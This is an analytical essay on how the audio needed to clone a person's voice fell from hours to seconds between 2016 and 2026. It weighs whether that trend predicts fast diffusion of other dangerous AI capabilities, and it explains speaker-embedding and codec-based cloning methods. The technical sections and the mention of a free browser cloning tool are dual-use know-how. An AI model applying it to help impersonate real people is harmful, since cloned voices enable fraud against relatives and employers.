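# Falling voice-cloning data requirements as a precedent for how fast dangerous AI capabilities become cheap

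## The claim that voice cloning shows how fast dangerous capabilities get cheap

Voice cloning generates new speech that sounds like a particular real person. It grew out of text-to-speech (TTS), software that turns written text into spoken audio, and now needs very little audio of the person it imitates. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) described Tacotron 2, a Google TTS system trained on 24.6 hours of recordings of one professional speaker. A little over six years later, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced Voice Engine, a model that copies a voice from a single 15-second sample. Voice Engine needs about 5,900 times less audio of its speaker than Tacotron 2 used.

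The fall in data requirements looks like a precedent because a cloned voice lets a fraudster pose as a relative or an employer. If a capability with obvious criminal uses came to need so little data within six years, others, such as AI help with hacking a power grid or engineering a virus, might become easy to obtain on a similar schedule. How far the precedent supports that forecast depends first on what the two figures measure, and they measure less than they seem to.

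### What 25 hours and 15 seconds count

Both figures count only *target audio*, meaning recordings of the person whose voice the system is to produce. They leave out *pretraining data*, the speech of many other people that developers use once to build a general model. The omission makes no difference for Tacotron 2, because Google's researchers trained it on a single speaker. The system had to learn English pronunciation, intonation and the sound of her voice from 24.6 hours of her speech. A general model has already learned pronunciation and intonation from pretraining, so it needs the clip only for the voice. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the amount of speech used to pretrain Voice Engine. The ratio of 5,900 therefore compares all the speech Tacotron 2 learned from with a small fraction of what Voice Engine learned from.

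The Google team trained every system in its comparison on the same 24.6 hours of recordings, and it did not look for the minimum amount needed either.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, write a system's performance as f(d), where d is the amount of data for the task. They suggest that pretraining on other data is like giving every user an extra amount c, so that performance becomes f(d + c). Here c measures how much task data the pretraining is worth, so an hour of other people's speech need not add an hour to c. If Voice Engine matched Tacotron 2 exactly and followed the same curve, its pretraining would be worth 24.6 hours of the target's own speech, minus 15 seconds. In this model, d can shrink almost to nothing as long as somebody supplies c. Tucker and colleagues count that as a real gain in data efficiency, and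 it is one for the person doing the cloning.

The two systems also use the target audio differently. Google's researchers trained Tacotron 2 on it, adjusting the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its speech came close to the recordings. Training one of Tacotron 2's two networks took 32 graphics processors. OpenAI describes Voice Engine as taking the clip as an input alongside the text, much as a chatbot takes a prompt. *Fine-tuning* lies between these approaches, with developers training an existing model further on a small set of the target's recordings. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), who surveyed the field in *Voice Cloning*, use the term *zero-shot* cloning only for systems that skip fine-tuning. In these systems, a separate module typically turns the clip into a *speaker embedding*, a short list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds, and the general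 model generates speech to match it. Azzuni and El Saddik also found that researchers disagree about whether "voice cloning" implies a small amount of audio, so published figures should be interpreted carefully.

Voice-cloning methods differ in how much of their cost recurs with each new voice. With Tacotron 2's approach, each further voice would have meant another long set of recordings and another full training run. Fine-tuning cut the recording time but still required lengthy training and a separate saved model for every speaker, which *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) gives as a reason the method scaled badly. Zero-shot cloning moves nearly all the expense into the *fixed cost* of building the general model, and leaves a very small *marginal cost* for each further voice. Shortly before the 2024 US election, *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief from the Center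 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the price of 30 minutes of audio in a chosen person's voice at under $10, which is a marginal cost. Forecasting who will be able to build such systems requires knowing the fixed cost. The fall from 25 hours of recordings to 15 seconds doesn't measure that cost, which may have risen.

All of this assumes that speech quality held steady as the data requirements fell. Researchers usually measure quality by *mean opinion score* (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Shen and colleagues had at least eight raters score each of 100 sentences synthesized by Tacotron 2, in half-point steps. The system averaged 4.53, and real recordings of the speaker averaged 4.58. When raters compared the two directly, they showed a small but statistically significant preference for the real speech, mostly because the system sometimes mispronounced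 a word.

Those scores measure naturalness. A clone also needs *speaker similarity*, the degree to which it sounds like the target, and a voice can sound natural without resembling anyone. Some researchers collect a second MOS for similarity. The organisers of the Voice Conversion Challenge, a recurring contest, rate identity on a four-step scale from "same, absolutely sure" to "different, absolutely sure", according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023). Software can also score similarity without listeners by comparing the speaker embeddings of a real and a synthetic clip. Shen and colleagues reported no similarity score, which is reasonable for a system with only one voice. OpenAI's announcement has neither kind of score, only the company's own description of speech that closely resembles the original speaker, so there is no common measure of quality for comparing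 the two systems.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the forecast runs as follows.

1. The target audio that a system needs to clone a voice at a given quality fell several thousandfold in about six years.
2. The smaller need for audio put cloning within reach of many more people.
3. Wider access led to more misuse.
4. Other dangerous AI capabilities resemble voice cloning in the respects that made this happen.
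5. Therefore those capabilities too will become cheap and widespread within a few years.

This argument is a reconstruction. No one seems to have published it in this form, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to people who have published parts of it.

In *Import AI #83*, an issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark (2018) made an early forecast based on a Baidu system that cloned voices from small samples. Its best results needed about a hundred samples and still sounded to him "like a troll speaking from the bottom of a well", but he thought real problems would come after "a few more compute turns". His forecast about voices has held up well. Clark did not use it to predict the timing of anything else, although the same issue introduced a long report on malicious uses of AI that he had helped to write.

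Tucker and colleagues come closest on the link between data and access. They use the term *access effect* for the way more actors can reach a given level of performance when it takes less data. One of their examples is deepfakes, which a system of the time could make from as few as 32 video frames. They argued that fakes requiring thousands of hours of video would have been much less disruptive. But they stop short of premise 3, because better data efficiency also helps people building defences. They call the net effect on misuse complex and leave it open.

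In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner reaches a very similar conclusion from different evidence. She argues that a fixed level of capability may be extremely expensive at first but "will rapidly become cheaper and more widely available", and that society should use the interval, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Her evidence is the falling cost of computing power and other inputs. She doesn't rely on voice cloning, so her conclusion could be right even if the voice-cloning precedent were worthless.

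### Data, money, skill and access

Published data figures and listening tests can establish whether voice cloning came to need less audio for the same quality, but not whether this made cloning available to more people, because "cheap" covers several barriers that fall at different times. A would-be cloner needs enough recordings of the target, money for software and hardware, the skill to use them, and access to a working system.

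OpenAI's Voice Engine, which supplies the low end of the comparison, needed 15 seconds of audio to clone a voice, but the public could not use it. OpenAI first developed the system in late 2022. In March 2024 the company described it publicly but declined to release it widely. A small group of partners used it under terms that forbade impersonation without consent or legal right, and a fraudster had almost no way to get access.

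Four years earlier, the barriers were quite different. Volkert and Ajder (2020), in *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, found plenty of free open-source software, most of it for swapping faces in video and a small part for rudimentary synthetic voices. Most of these tools required some programming knowledge and a powerful graphics processor, but people without them could pay a website or a private seller to do the work. Academic and industrial researchers had the better techniques and had not made them publicly accessible.

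By August 2026 all of these barriers were low. *Attack Technique* (2026) describes a free web page, SoundTools.io, which records the user reading a paragraph aloud, downloads just over a gigabyte of models and clones the voice in the browser. On the "High quality" setting, generating a sentence took 60 to 150 seconds.

The shrinking need for target audio probably contributed little to that change for politicians and actors, because hours of their speech were already online. For private people it mattered a great deal, but not evenly along the way. Azzuni and El Saddik cap few-shot cloning, which fine-tunes a model on very little audio, at five minutes of recordings, on the ground that more is hard to obtain in real life. If that is right, the fall from 24.6 hours to five minutes, a factor of almost 300, did little for someone who wanted to imitate a neighbour until the requirement came close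 to five minutes. The further fall to 15 seconds, a factor of 20, mostly made an already feasible job easier. Access need not rise in proportion to the fall in data, so premise 2 needs separate evidence of when usable tools appeared, what they cost, what hardware they ran on and how much their users had to know.

### From access to harm, and from voices to other capabilities

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, use voice cloning to illustrate how a capability leads to misuse. Malicious actors must first know about the capability and believe in it, then be able to deploy it, and then find it profitable enough to continue. Several of these conditions don't depend on AI. A gang that already runs phone scams can add a cloned voice to its existing routine, and in the United States it could easily fake the caller's number to make the call seem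 to come from a family member. They add that once a tool is easy to use and profitable, the process works like a ratchet, because access generally can't be taken back.

The evidence for this step is records of fraud and impersonation, preferably compared with earlier predictions. These records are imperfect because the number of reported cases also depends on how many victims notice and report. Early signs of misuse were weak. Volkert and Ajder searched more than 200 dark-web marketplaces, forums and channels and found only one notable seller of deepfakes. They thought this was probably both because the freely available tools were still too poor for crime and because anyone who openly sold or bought criminal deepfakes risked attracting police attention. By late 2024 CSIS described a sharp rise in AI-enabled financial fraud, where synthetic text and audio gave criminals a substantial advantage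 over older methods. It found much less uptake in spreading false stories, where a real photograph with a misleading caption works about as well and costs next to nothing. So access seems to lead to misuse mainly where the new tool has an advantage over older methods.

Defences matter too. In a threat assessment for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tim Hwang (2020) expected crude deepfakes to become easier to make as the tools became commodities, but thought detection could largely contain them. He worried more about tailored fakes from technically sophisticated actors, though he expected the availability of data, the time needed for training and the need to avoid attribution to constrain them. Short-sample cloning weakens the data and training constraints but doesn't change the risk of getting caught.

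The argument depends mostly on premise 4, that other dangerous capabilities resemble voice cloning, and data about voices provide very little support for it. Voice cloning came to need far less recorded speech from a particular person, and AI help with hacking a power grid or engineering a virus has no obvious equivalent to that input. The barriers there are more likely to be the computing power behind a capable model, the skills the user still lacks and, for the virus, a laboratory and materials. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies the access effect to computing power. The largest investor reaches a capability first, and an actor with a moderate budget reaches it later as training becomes more efficient. This is a reason to expect some resemblance in the cost of models, but not in access to a laboratory. Premise 4 needs support from cost models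 of this kind and from direct comparisons between capabilities.

The argument also has a selection problem. Voice cloning comes to mind as a precedent because its data requirement fell so sharply, and a case picked for its outcome is a poor guide to how often that outcome occurs. A fairer test would choose capabilities without regard to whether they became cheap, and include any that stayed expensive.

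Even if the resemblance were perfect, the "about six years" in premise 1 would measure the wrong interval. It runs from one company's research paper to another company's preview of a product it was holding back. The forecast concerns the *diffusion lag*, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability at similar quality. For short-sample cloning, that lag begins when somebody first copied a voice convincingly from a brief clip and ends when ordinary people could do it equally well with tools they could easily get. The lag could be one year or ten, and the ratio of 5,900 would be the same.

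## How much audio each system was reported to need, 2016 to 2026

Between 2016 and 2026, developers published about a dozen figures for how much audio a system needed to produce a particular voice, including 24.6 hours for Tacotron 2 and 15 seconds for Voice Engine. Some figures give the size of a dataset that researchers already had. Others are a company's description of its own product, with no published experiment to support it. A few come from researchers who compared results across several lengths of audio, and only one of those tests went down to a single second.

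### Where the figures come from

In *WaveNet*, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) described a network that generates sound waves directly, and Tacotron 2 later used a modified version of it as its final stage. They trained the English version on 24.6 hours of speech from a professional female speaker and the Mandarin version on 34.8 hours, both from the databases behind Google's existing TTS systems. Shen and colleagues report the same length, language and kind of speaker for Tacotron 2, so they very probably used the same recordings. If so, the 24.6 hours reported for Tacotron 2 reflects how much speech Google had already collected for older products.

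The WaveNet paper also reports a far smaller figure of about 24 minutes per speaker, from an experiment in which a single network learned the voices of 109 people from 44 hours of speech. Without any text to read, that network produced only word-like babble. *Deep Voice 2*, by Arık, Diamos and colleagues at Baidu (2017), describes a similar result with text, using a model that learned 108 voices from 44 hours, again about 24 minutes each (a later Baidu paper says about 20). All 108 people were in the training data, so this was not yet a way to copy a new person's voice. The best version averaged 3.53 for naturalness, against 4.65 for real recordings, and the researchers left open how little audio per speaker high-quality speech required.

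In 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a speech editor that could build new sentences in a recorded person's voice. It needed around 20 minutes of speech, according to TechRadar's *Adobe has created Photoshop for your voice (sort of)*, and Adobe hoped to reduce that amount. Its developer, Zeyu Jin, said in fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that the demonstration did not use deep learning.

Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, said it could copy anyone's voice from one minute of audio. The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice from just 1 minute* (2017) reported the claim on 24 April, almost eight months before the Tacotron 2 paper. Scientific American explained that the system first learned to generate speech in general and then adapted to a new voice. NVIDIA's *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio* reported that the general training used recordings of two people reading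 audiobooks for ten hours each, and called the demonstration clips of American politicians "not completely believable".

The 15-second figure for Voice Engine is the same type of claim. A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), adds that by November 2023 the company was selling access to six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. The system dated from late 2022, more than a year before OpenAI announced it. Neither post reports a trial with shorter clips. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, likewise lists cloning from three seconds of audio as a feature.

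Researchers at Baidu, Google and Microsoft tested how well their systems cloned voices from small amounts of audio. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) counted clips rather than seconds, comparing results with one to ten clips and, in a smaller experiment, up to 100. *Baidu voice clone*, a press article on the work, reported that each clip lasted no more than five seconds, so the tests used from a few seconds to at most about eight minutes of audio. Similarity improved with more audio, rising on a four-point scale from 2.59 with one clip to 3.16 with ten when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. On the same scale, two real recordings of one person scored 3.91 and recordings of different people scored 1.52.

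A few months later, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a version of Tacotron 2 with an added network that turns a short clip into a speaker embedding. The main results used clips of about five seconds, and a separate test compared lengths from one to ten seconds. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, tested VALL-E and an earlier zero-shot system, YourTTS, on clips of three, five and ten seconds. Three seconds was the shortest length tested, so VALL-E might have managed with less.

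| System | Date | Audio of the target | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet (Google DeepMind) | September 2016 | 24.6 hours (English), 34.8 hours (Mandarin) | Audio used |
| VoCo (Adobe) | November 2016 | About 20 minutes | Company's claim |
| Lyrebird | April 2017 | 1 minute | Company's claim |
| Deep Voice 2 (Baidu) | May 2017 | 20 to 25 minutes per speaker | Audio used |
| Tacotron 2 (Google) | December 2017 | 24.6 hours | Audio used |
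| Few-sample cloning (Baidu) | February 2018 | 1 to 100 clips of up to 5 seconds | Tested range, no minimum found |
| Speaker-encoder system (Google) | June 2018 | About 5 seconds | Audio used, with lengths of 1 to 10 seconds tested |
| YourTTS | 2022 | 3 seconds | Shortest clip in Microsoft's later test |
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Shortest clip tested |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Late 2022, announced March 2024 | 15 seconds | Company's claim |
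| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba) | January 2026 | 3 seconds | Company's claim |

Accounts differ on whether 15.ai, a free web tool from 2020, needed 15 minutes or 15 seconds of audio. This hardly matters for the trend, since both are longer than the five seconds Google's researchers used in 2018.

### How fast the requirement fell

A forecaster can turn these figures into a rate. If the requirement falls from A₀ to A₁ over a time T, it halves log₂(A₀/A₁) times, and each halving takes an average of T/log₂(A₀/A₁). Between Tacotron 2 and Voice Engine, the requirement fell by a factor of 5,900, or 12.5 halvings. The two announcements were 75 months apart, so the requirement halved every six months on average.

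Keeping Tacotron 2 as the starting point and changing only the end point gives quite different rates.

| End point | Months after Tacotron 2 | Factor | Halvings | Time per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's speaker-encoder system, 5 seconds | 6 | 17,700 | 14.1 | 13 days |
| VALL-E, 3 seconds | 61 | 29,500 | 14.9 | 4 months |
| Voice Engine, 15 seconds | 75 | 5,900 | 12.5 | 6 months |
| Qwen3-TTS, 3 seconds | 97 | 29,500 | 14.9 | 6.5 months |

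The fastest of these rates is about fifteen times the slowest. Voice Engine's rate also depends on which date is used for it. Counting from late 2022, when OpenAI first developed the system, shortens the halving time to just under five months.

The points don't lie on one curve, so a better curve fit would not help. Between Lyrebird's claim in April 2017 and the Tacotron 2 paper that December, the published figure rose by a factor of nearly 1,500. It rose again between Google's five seconds in 2018 and Voice Engine's 15 seconds in 2024. A trend drawn through only those last two systems would show the requirement doubling about every three and a half years.

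This is probably because the developers had different aims. Google's Tacotron 2 team wanted the most natural speech possible from a single voice and had a large studio dataset. Lyrebird wanted to copy any voice from very little audio and accepted much rougher results. Plotting both systems on one trend line makes this difference in aims look like technical progress.

A series limited to systems meant to copy a chosen person's voice from little audio is more consistent. The requirement fell from 20 minutes (VoCo, 2016) to one minute (Lyrebird, 2017), five seconds (Google, 2018) and three seconds (VALL-E, 2023), where it remains in 2026. Nearly all of the fall happened in the first 19 months, when the requirement halved about every ten weeks. Over the following seven and a half years it fell by less than half. This series mixes claims with tests and ignores quality, which was poor at the start,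 so the ten-week halving time deserves no more trust than the six-month one. But it suggests that the "about six years" in the forecast comes from the choice of systems, because by mid-2018 researchers could already make a recognisable, if imperfect, copy from a few seconds of audio.

### Whether Tacotron needed 25 hours at all

The factor of 5,900 also assumes that 24.6 hours was a requirement. Chung, Wang and colleagues at Google and MIT tested this within a year on Tacotron, the predecessor of Tacotron 2. For *Semi-Supervised Training for Improving Data Efficiency in End-to-End Speech Synthesis* (2018), they trained it on less and less of one American speaker's recordings, from about 40 hours down to 12 minutes, and listened to the results. Anything from 10 to 40 hours sounded almost equally good. Between 3 and 10 hours they noticed minor degradation, but the speech "still sounds very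 good". At 24 minutes the system could no longer produce intelligible speech, and at 12 minutes it produced gibberish, even though the recordings still contained every speech sound of English.

These were the researchers' own impressions, without a formal listening test for each amount, and Tacotron 2 might respond a little differently. Still, they make it hard to treat 25 hours as a requirement. The fall to 15 seconds is a factor of 2,400 if 10 hours would have been enough, and 720 if 3 hours would have been. The halving time changes much less, to between seven and eight months, because cutting the starting figure from 25 hours to 3 removes only about three halvings.

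To make 24 minutes enough, Chung and colleagues first trained the part of the system that produces sound on 44 hours of other people's speech, mostly in British accents and without transcripts. After that, 24 minutes of the American speaker was enough for intelligible speech. In side-by-side comparisons, raters preferred this version 62 per cent of the time and the version without this extra training 3 per cent. However, the version without it was unintelligible, and the researchers used a crude method of generating the final sound, so the result doesn't show that 24 minutes could match Tacotron 2.

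Amazon researchers came closer to comparing systems at equal quality. In *Effect of data reduction on sequence-to-sequence neural TTS*, Latorre, Lachowicz and colleagues (2018) used recordings of seven speakers to train systems modelled on Tacotron 2. They measured data in utterances, with roughly a thousand per hour of audio. Listeners rated the systems side by side for naturalness on a scale from 0 to 100.

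A model trained on 8,500 utterances from each of the seven speakers beat models trained on 8,500 or even 15,000 utterances from the target speaker alone. The single-speaker model did better only when trained on 25,000 utterances, close to Tacotron 2's 24.6 hours, with a median score of 68 against 67. The last ten hours or so of audio therefore improved the speech very slightly, though this comparison rested on one speaker, the only one with that much material.

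The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much of the target's speech can be replaced by other people's. A model trained on 5,000 utterances from the target and 30,000 from the six other speakers scored about the same as one trained on 15,000 from the target alone. In the model by Tucker and colleagues, pretraining acts like an extra amount c of the target's data. Here, 30 hours of other voices gave a c of about ten hours. The estimate rests on only three speakers, and a different mix of voices could easily change it.

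Latorre and colleagues also trained a model on only 1,250 utterances from the target speaker, or about an hour and a quarter, plus 5,000 from each of the other six. Listeners preferred its speech to that of an older system that stitched together snippets from between 8,500 and 25,000 of the target's utterances. They also judged it about as similar to the target as the best single-speaker model. But training still took about 31 hours of speech in total, more than Google had used for Tacotron 2, because the researchers had mostly replaced the target's recordings with other people's.

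Reliability improved even more than naturalness. Amazon's single-speaker models often skipped sounds, repeated phrases or got stuck. With 25,000 training utterances, they produced only 69 per cent of test sentences without faults, compared with 91 per cent for models trained on the mixed data with 1,250 target utterances. The listening tests left out the faulty sentences, which makes the single-speaker models look better than they were. However, Shen and colleagues found no repeated words and only one case of skipped words in 100 sentences from Tacotron 2, so the failures may be partly due to Amazon's version or its recordings.

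Shen and colleagues acknowledge that Tacotron 2's average score of 4.53 could have been inflated, because the test sentences came from the same dataset as the training material and shared some of its words and patterns. The system averaged 4.15 on 37 news headlines, so even 25 hours of one person's speech did not give the same quality on every kind of text.

Voice cloning needed much less audio before the neural systems of 2016 and 2017. Latorre and colleagues cite work from 2009 that adapted a model of an average voice to a particular speaker and reached reasonable quality with as little as three minutes of that speaker's audio. Methods of that kind tended to sound muffled, and the neural systems sounded far better. A trend that starts in 2016 or 2017 therefore starts from a temporary peak in the amount of audio needed. From three minutes in 2009 to Voice Engine's 15 seconds, the requirement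 fell by a factor of 12 in fifteen years.

The forecast's first premise is about how much audio a given quality requires, and the most useful comparison for that is in *Non-Autoregressive TTS with Explicit Duration Modelling for Low-Resource Highly Expressive Speech* (2021). With 15 minutes of recordings from a very expressive speaker, a newer design matched a Tacotron 2-based model trained on all ten hours of that speaker's recordings, and with 30 minutes it did significantly better. The newer design was also trained on synthetic speech, so here too something else made up for the missing recordings. The newer system matched the older model's quality with 40 times less target audio, probably in part because the older model was trained on more than it needed. That is a large reduction, but far smaller than 5,900-fold.

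### Why the figure stops at a few seconds

Cloning needs some speech to copy, so the requirement can't keep halving. Jia and colleagues tested clips of different lengths and found that clones sounded less like the target when the clip was shorter than three seconds. Listeners rated similarity at 2.85 out of 5 with one second of audio, 3.17 with two and 3.31 with three, with no further gain at five or ten seconds. Speaker-recognition software also had a higher error rate for one-second clips, at 17 per cent, compared with between 10 and 12 per cent for all the longer ones.

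Jia and colleagues attribute the levelling off after three seconds to their system's speaker embedding, which was too small to hold the extra detail in a longer clip. The drop below two seconds has more to do with how few speech sounds such a short clip contains. Van den Oord and colleagues equate 300 milliseconds with two or three phonemes, the sounds that make up words. At that rate a one-second clip contains seven to ten, and English has around forty. The system has to estimate how the person would pronounce the rest, based on other people with similar voices. A better model can estimate this more accurately, but it can't recover a habit of speech that the clip doesn't contain.

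For the same reason, a longer clip can still help. Wang and colleagues used software to score how closely VALL-E's output matched each of 108 speakers. The score rose from 0.382 with a three-second clip to 0.484 with ten seconds. Some of that rise comes from the scoring method, because the score for genuine recordings of the same people also rose, from 0.546 to 0.620. As a share of the genuine recordings' score, VALL-E's rose from 70 to 78 per cent. This may partly explain why OpenAI asked for 15 seconds when a rival laboratory was working with three. Most people can easily supply 15 seconds, so a company gains little by asking for less.

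Extrapolating the earlier trend fails once systems reach this floor. The Qwen Team's January 2026 report gives three seconds of audio, the same as VALL-E in January 2023. From Tacotron 2 to VALL-E, the requirement had halved about every four months on average. If it had kept falling at that rate, cloning would have needed about 7 milliseconds of audio by January 2026, much less than the length of a single phoneme.

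Voice cloning did improve in the meantime in ways that clip length doesn't measure. Qwen3-TTS works in ten languages, and its fastest version begins speaking about a tenth of a second after it receives text. Similarity can also improve while the clip stays the same length. When Wang and colleagues gave YourTTS and VALL-E three-second clips of people reading audiobooks, the software scored YourTTS at 0.337, VALL-E at 0.580 and genuine recordings at 0.754. VALL-E therefore closed more than half of the gap between YourTTS and genuine recordings.

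## Why a few seconds of a voice came to be enough

VALL-E and YourTTS were given clips of the same length, so VALL-E's lead must have come from the model and the speech its developers trained it on. The longer fall from hours to seconds happened in much the same way, as developers gradually found ways to learn more from other people's recordings and so needed less of the target's speech.

### One model for many voices

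Tacotron 2 has no setting for who is speaking. One of its networks turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is from moment to moment, and the other turns the spectrogram into sound. Because Shen and colleagues trained both on one woman's speech, nobody could change the voice while keeping what the networks had learned about speaking English.

In Baidu's Deep Voice 2, Arık and colleagues separated these by giving each speaker an embedding of 16 or 32 numbers in each part of the system and having all speakers share nearly everything else. The embeddings began as random numbers, and training adjusted them together with the shared parameters until the output came close to the recordings. In the part that predicts pitch, for instance, all speakers share one average pitch, and a speaker's embedding raises or lowers it. Replacing a man's embedding with a woman's gives a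 sentence a female pitch pattern without changing the words.

About 24 minutes of recordings from each of 108 people could be enough because everyone's recordings helped to train the shared parameters. A software classifier matched the best version's output to the right speaker 99.9 per cent of the time, about as often as it did for real recordings. A few dozen numbers per speaker can therefore distinguish 108 voices, though that is easier than copying one convincingly. The researchers left open whether they could add a new person by training only a new embedding.

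### Fitting a new voice or predicting it

In their 2018 work on cloning from a few clips, Arık and colleagues tried this, along with two alternatives. Let f(t; W, e) be the speech the model generates from text t, where W stands for the shared parameters and e for the speaker's embedding. The loss L measures how far that speech is from the real recording a. Pretraining on many speakers produces good shared parameters, Ŵ, and an embedding ê for each training speaker. The simplest way to add someone is to keep Ŵ fixed and search for the embedding that best fits their clips:

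minimise over e: the average of L(f(t; Ŵ, e), a) over the target's clips

The search can also change the shared parameters, starting from Ŵ, which amounts to fine-tuning the whole model:

minimise over W and e: the average of L(f(t; W, e), a) over the target's clips

The researchers call both of these *speaker adaptation*. In *speaker encoding*, they instead train a separate network g, with parameters Θ, to predict a speaker's embedding from a set of clips A:

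minimise over Θ: the average of |g(A; Θ) − ê| over the training speakers

This last average doesn't involve the target. Developers finish the fitting before anyone chooses a person to clone, and cloning then means running g once on the new clips.

| Method | Time to clone a voice | Numbers stored per voice | Transcript of the clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, embedding only | About 8 hours | 128 | Needed |
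| Adaptation, whole model | 30 seconds to 5 minutes | About 25 million | Needed |
| Encoding | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 512 | Not needed |

Adjusting only 128 numbers takes longest because the search needs many more rounds to settle.

With a single clip, the best encoding method produced more natural speech than whole-model adaptation, scoring 2.93 out of 5 against 2.32, and the two tied on similarity. With ten clips, whole-model adaptation scored higher on both. A model with 25 million adjustable parameters easily fits the quirks of one short clip, and more clips correct for that. Encoding is therefore the better choice when a cloner has only a few seconds of audio, and adaptation is better when there is more. Chen, Assael and colleagues at DeepMind compared the same three strategies in *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech* (2018) and reported the best naturalness and similarity of the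 time from a few minutes of audio.

Both methods depend heavily on the variety of speakers in the pretraining data, as another Baidu experiment shows. After pretraining on 820 hours of audiobooks from 2,484 people, embedding-only adaptation scored 2.95 out of 4 for similarity with ten clips. After pretraining on just 84 people, it scored 2.37 with either ten or 100 clips. Speaker encoders also worked poorly on new voices after pretraining on the smaller group. The comparison is loose because the two experiments cloned different people, but the smaller dataset had cleaner recordings, which should have improved its results. An embedding can only select a voice from the range the model has learned, and if that range comes from 84 people, even the best choice may not sound much like the target.

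### How many other voices it takes

Jia and colleagues trained their speaker encoder on a different task, deciding whether two clips come from the same person. This task needs neither transcripts nor clean recordings, so they could use 36 million voice-search clips from 18,000 people in the United States. The median clip lasted 3.9 seconds, which implies a total of roughly 39,000 hours. They then froze the encoder and trained a version of Tacotron 2 to produce speech from text and the encoder's embedding of a voice, using much smaller sets of transcribed recordings. The larger of these had 436 hours from about 1,200 audiobook readers.

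The advantage of training the encoder separately was that it could learn from far more people. Separate training did not improve the clones by itself. When both networks learned from the same 1,200 readers, listeners rated similarity at 2.23 out of 5 with separate training and 2.44 with the better of two jointly trained versions.

| Speech used to train the encoder | Speakers | Embedding size | Similarity (out of 5) |
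|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 1,200 | 64 | 2.23 |
| Noisier audiobooks | 1,200 | 64 | 2.27 |
| Noisier audiobooks and one celebrity dataset | 2,400 | 256 | 2.43 |
| Noisier audiobooks and two celebrity datasets | 8,400 | 256 | 2.54 |
| Google voice searches | 18,000 | 256 | 3.03 |

On the same scale, two real clips of one reader scored 4.33, and clips of two different readers of the same gender scored 1.83. The clones' scores therefore rose from about a sixth of the way from the lower score to the higher to about halfway, without any more audio of the target.

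This is good evidence that pretraining on other people's speech made short clips more useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of speakers. The embedding also grew from 64 to 256 numbers partway through. Similarity rose by only 0.11 between 2,400 and 8,400 speakers, with the embedding size constant. Well over half of the total gain came with the switch to voice searches, which roughly doubled the number of speakers but also provided more than 20 times as many clips. Some of the improvement attributed to more speakers probably came from more speech per speaker or more varied recordings.

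The network that generates the speech also needs varied training voices. Jia and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained this network on 98 people from VCTK, a set of mostly British recordings. When it copied audiobook readers, listeners found the speech natural (4.28) but rated its similarity to the reader's voice at 1.82, about the same as for two different people of the same gender. A network trained on the 1,200 audiobook readers scored 2.77 for similarity when copying the VCTK speakers.

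### Why longer clips stopped helping

Similarity levelled off at three to five seconds of audio because of how this encoder works. It divides a clip into 0.8-second windows, one starting every 0.4 seconds, computes 256 numbers for each window, and averages them across windows. A three-second clip has six full windows and a ten-second clip has 24. The extra windows make the average more reliable, but it is still a set of 256 numbers that barely change after the first few seconds.

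Training also makes the encoder discard detail. To match clips of the same person, it has to filter out whatever varies between them, including much of the rhythm and melody of speech, called *prosody*. A longer clip contains more of a person's habits of prosody, but the embedding can hold little of that information. Jia and colleagues suspected that their clones lost such nuances but kept broad features such as pitch range.

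If the embedding is the bottleneck, methods that avoid it should keep improving with more audio. In the Baidu experiment with 84 pretraining speakers, similarity under whole-model adaptation rose from 2.55 with one clip to 3.14 with 100. *SEF-VC* (2023) describes a system that converts one person's recorded speech into another's voice without using a speaker embedding. The network can draw on any part of the reference clip as it generates each moment of speech. Similarity kept rising with longer clips, and the system beat a version that used an embedding. The researchers suggest that a single embedding can't convey details such as how a person's pitch moves over time.

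### Continuing a recording

VALL-E doesn't use a speaker embedding either. Wang and colleagues used an existing audio codec, a program that compresses sound, to turn speech into a sequence of codes. The codec produces 75 frames a second with eight codes in each, and every code is one of 1,024 possible values. A three-second clip becomes 1,800 codes and a ten-second clip becomes 6,000, so a longer clip gives the model more input.

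VALL-E generates speech much as a chatbot generates text, by predicting what comes next. It models p(C | x, C̃), the probability of the new codes C given the text's speech sounds x and the clip's codes C̃. One network predicts the first code of each frame, frame by frame. This code carries most of the information, including much of the speaker's identity. A second network fills in the remaining seven codes, which add finer detail.

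The network for the leading codes learned by continuing recordings, mostly of people reading audiobooks. A reader's voice rarely changes halfway through a passage, so the network had to keep the same voice to predict accurately. To clone someone, the user supplies a clip as the start of a recording, puts the clip's transcript before the new text, and lets the model continue. The new speech also tends to keep any echo or angry tone in the clip.

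When Wang and colleagues removed the clip from the input to this network, the similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the share of words that speech-recognition software got wrong stayed at 5.9 per cent. The network therefore takes the voice from the clip and the words from the text. The test doesn't show how much of VALL-E's lead over earlier systems came from its design, because VALL-E also trained on much more speech, 60,000 hours from about 7,000 people, compared with at most about 600 hours for the earlier systems.

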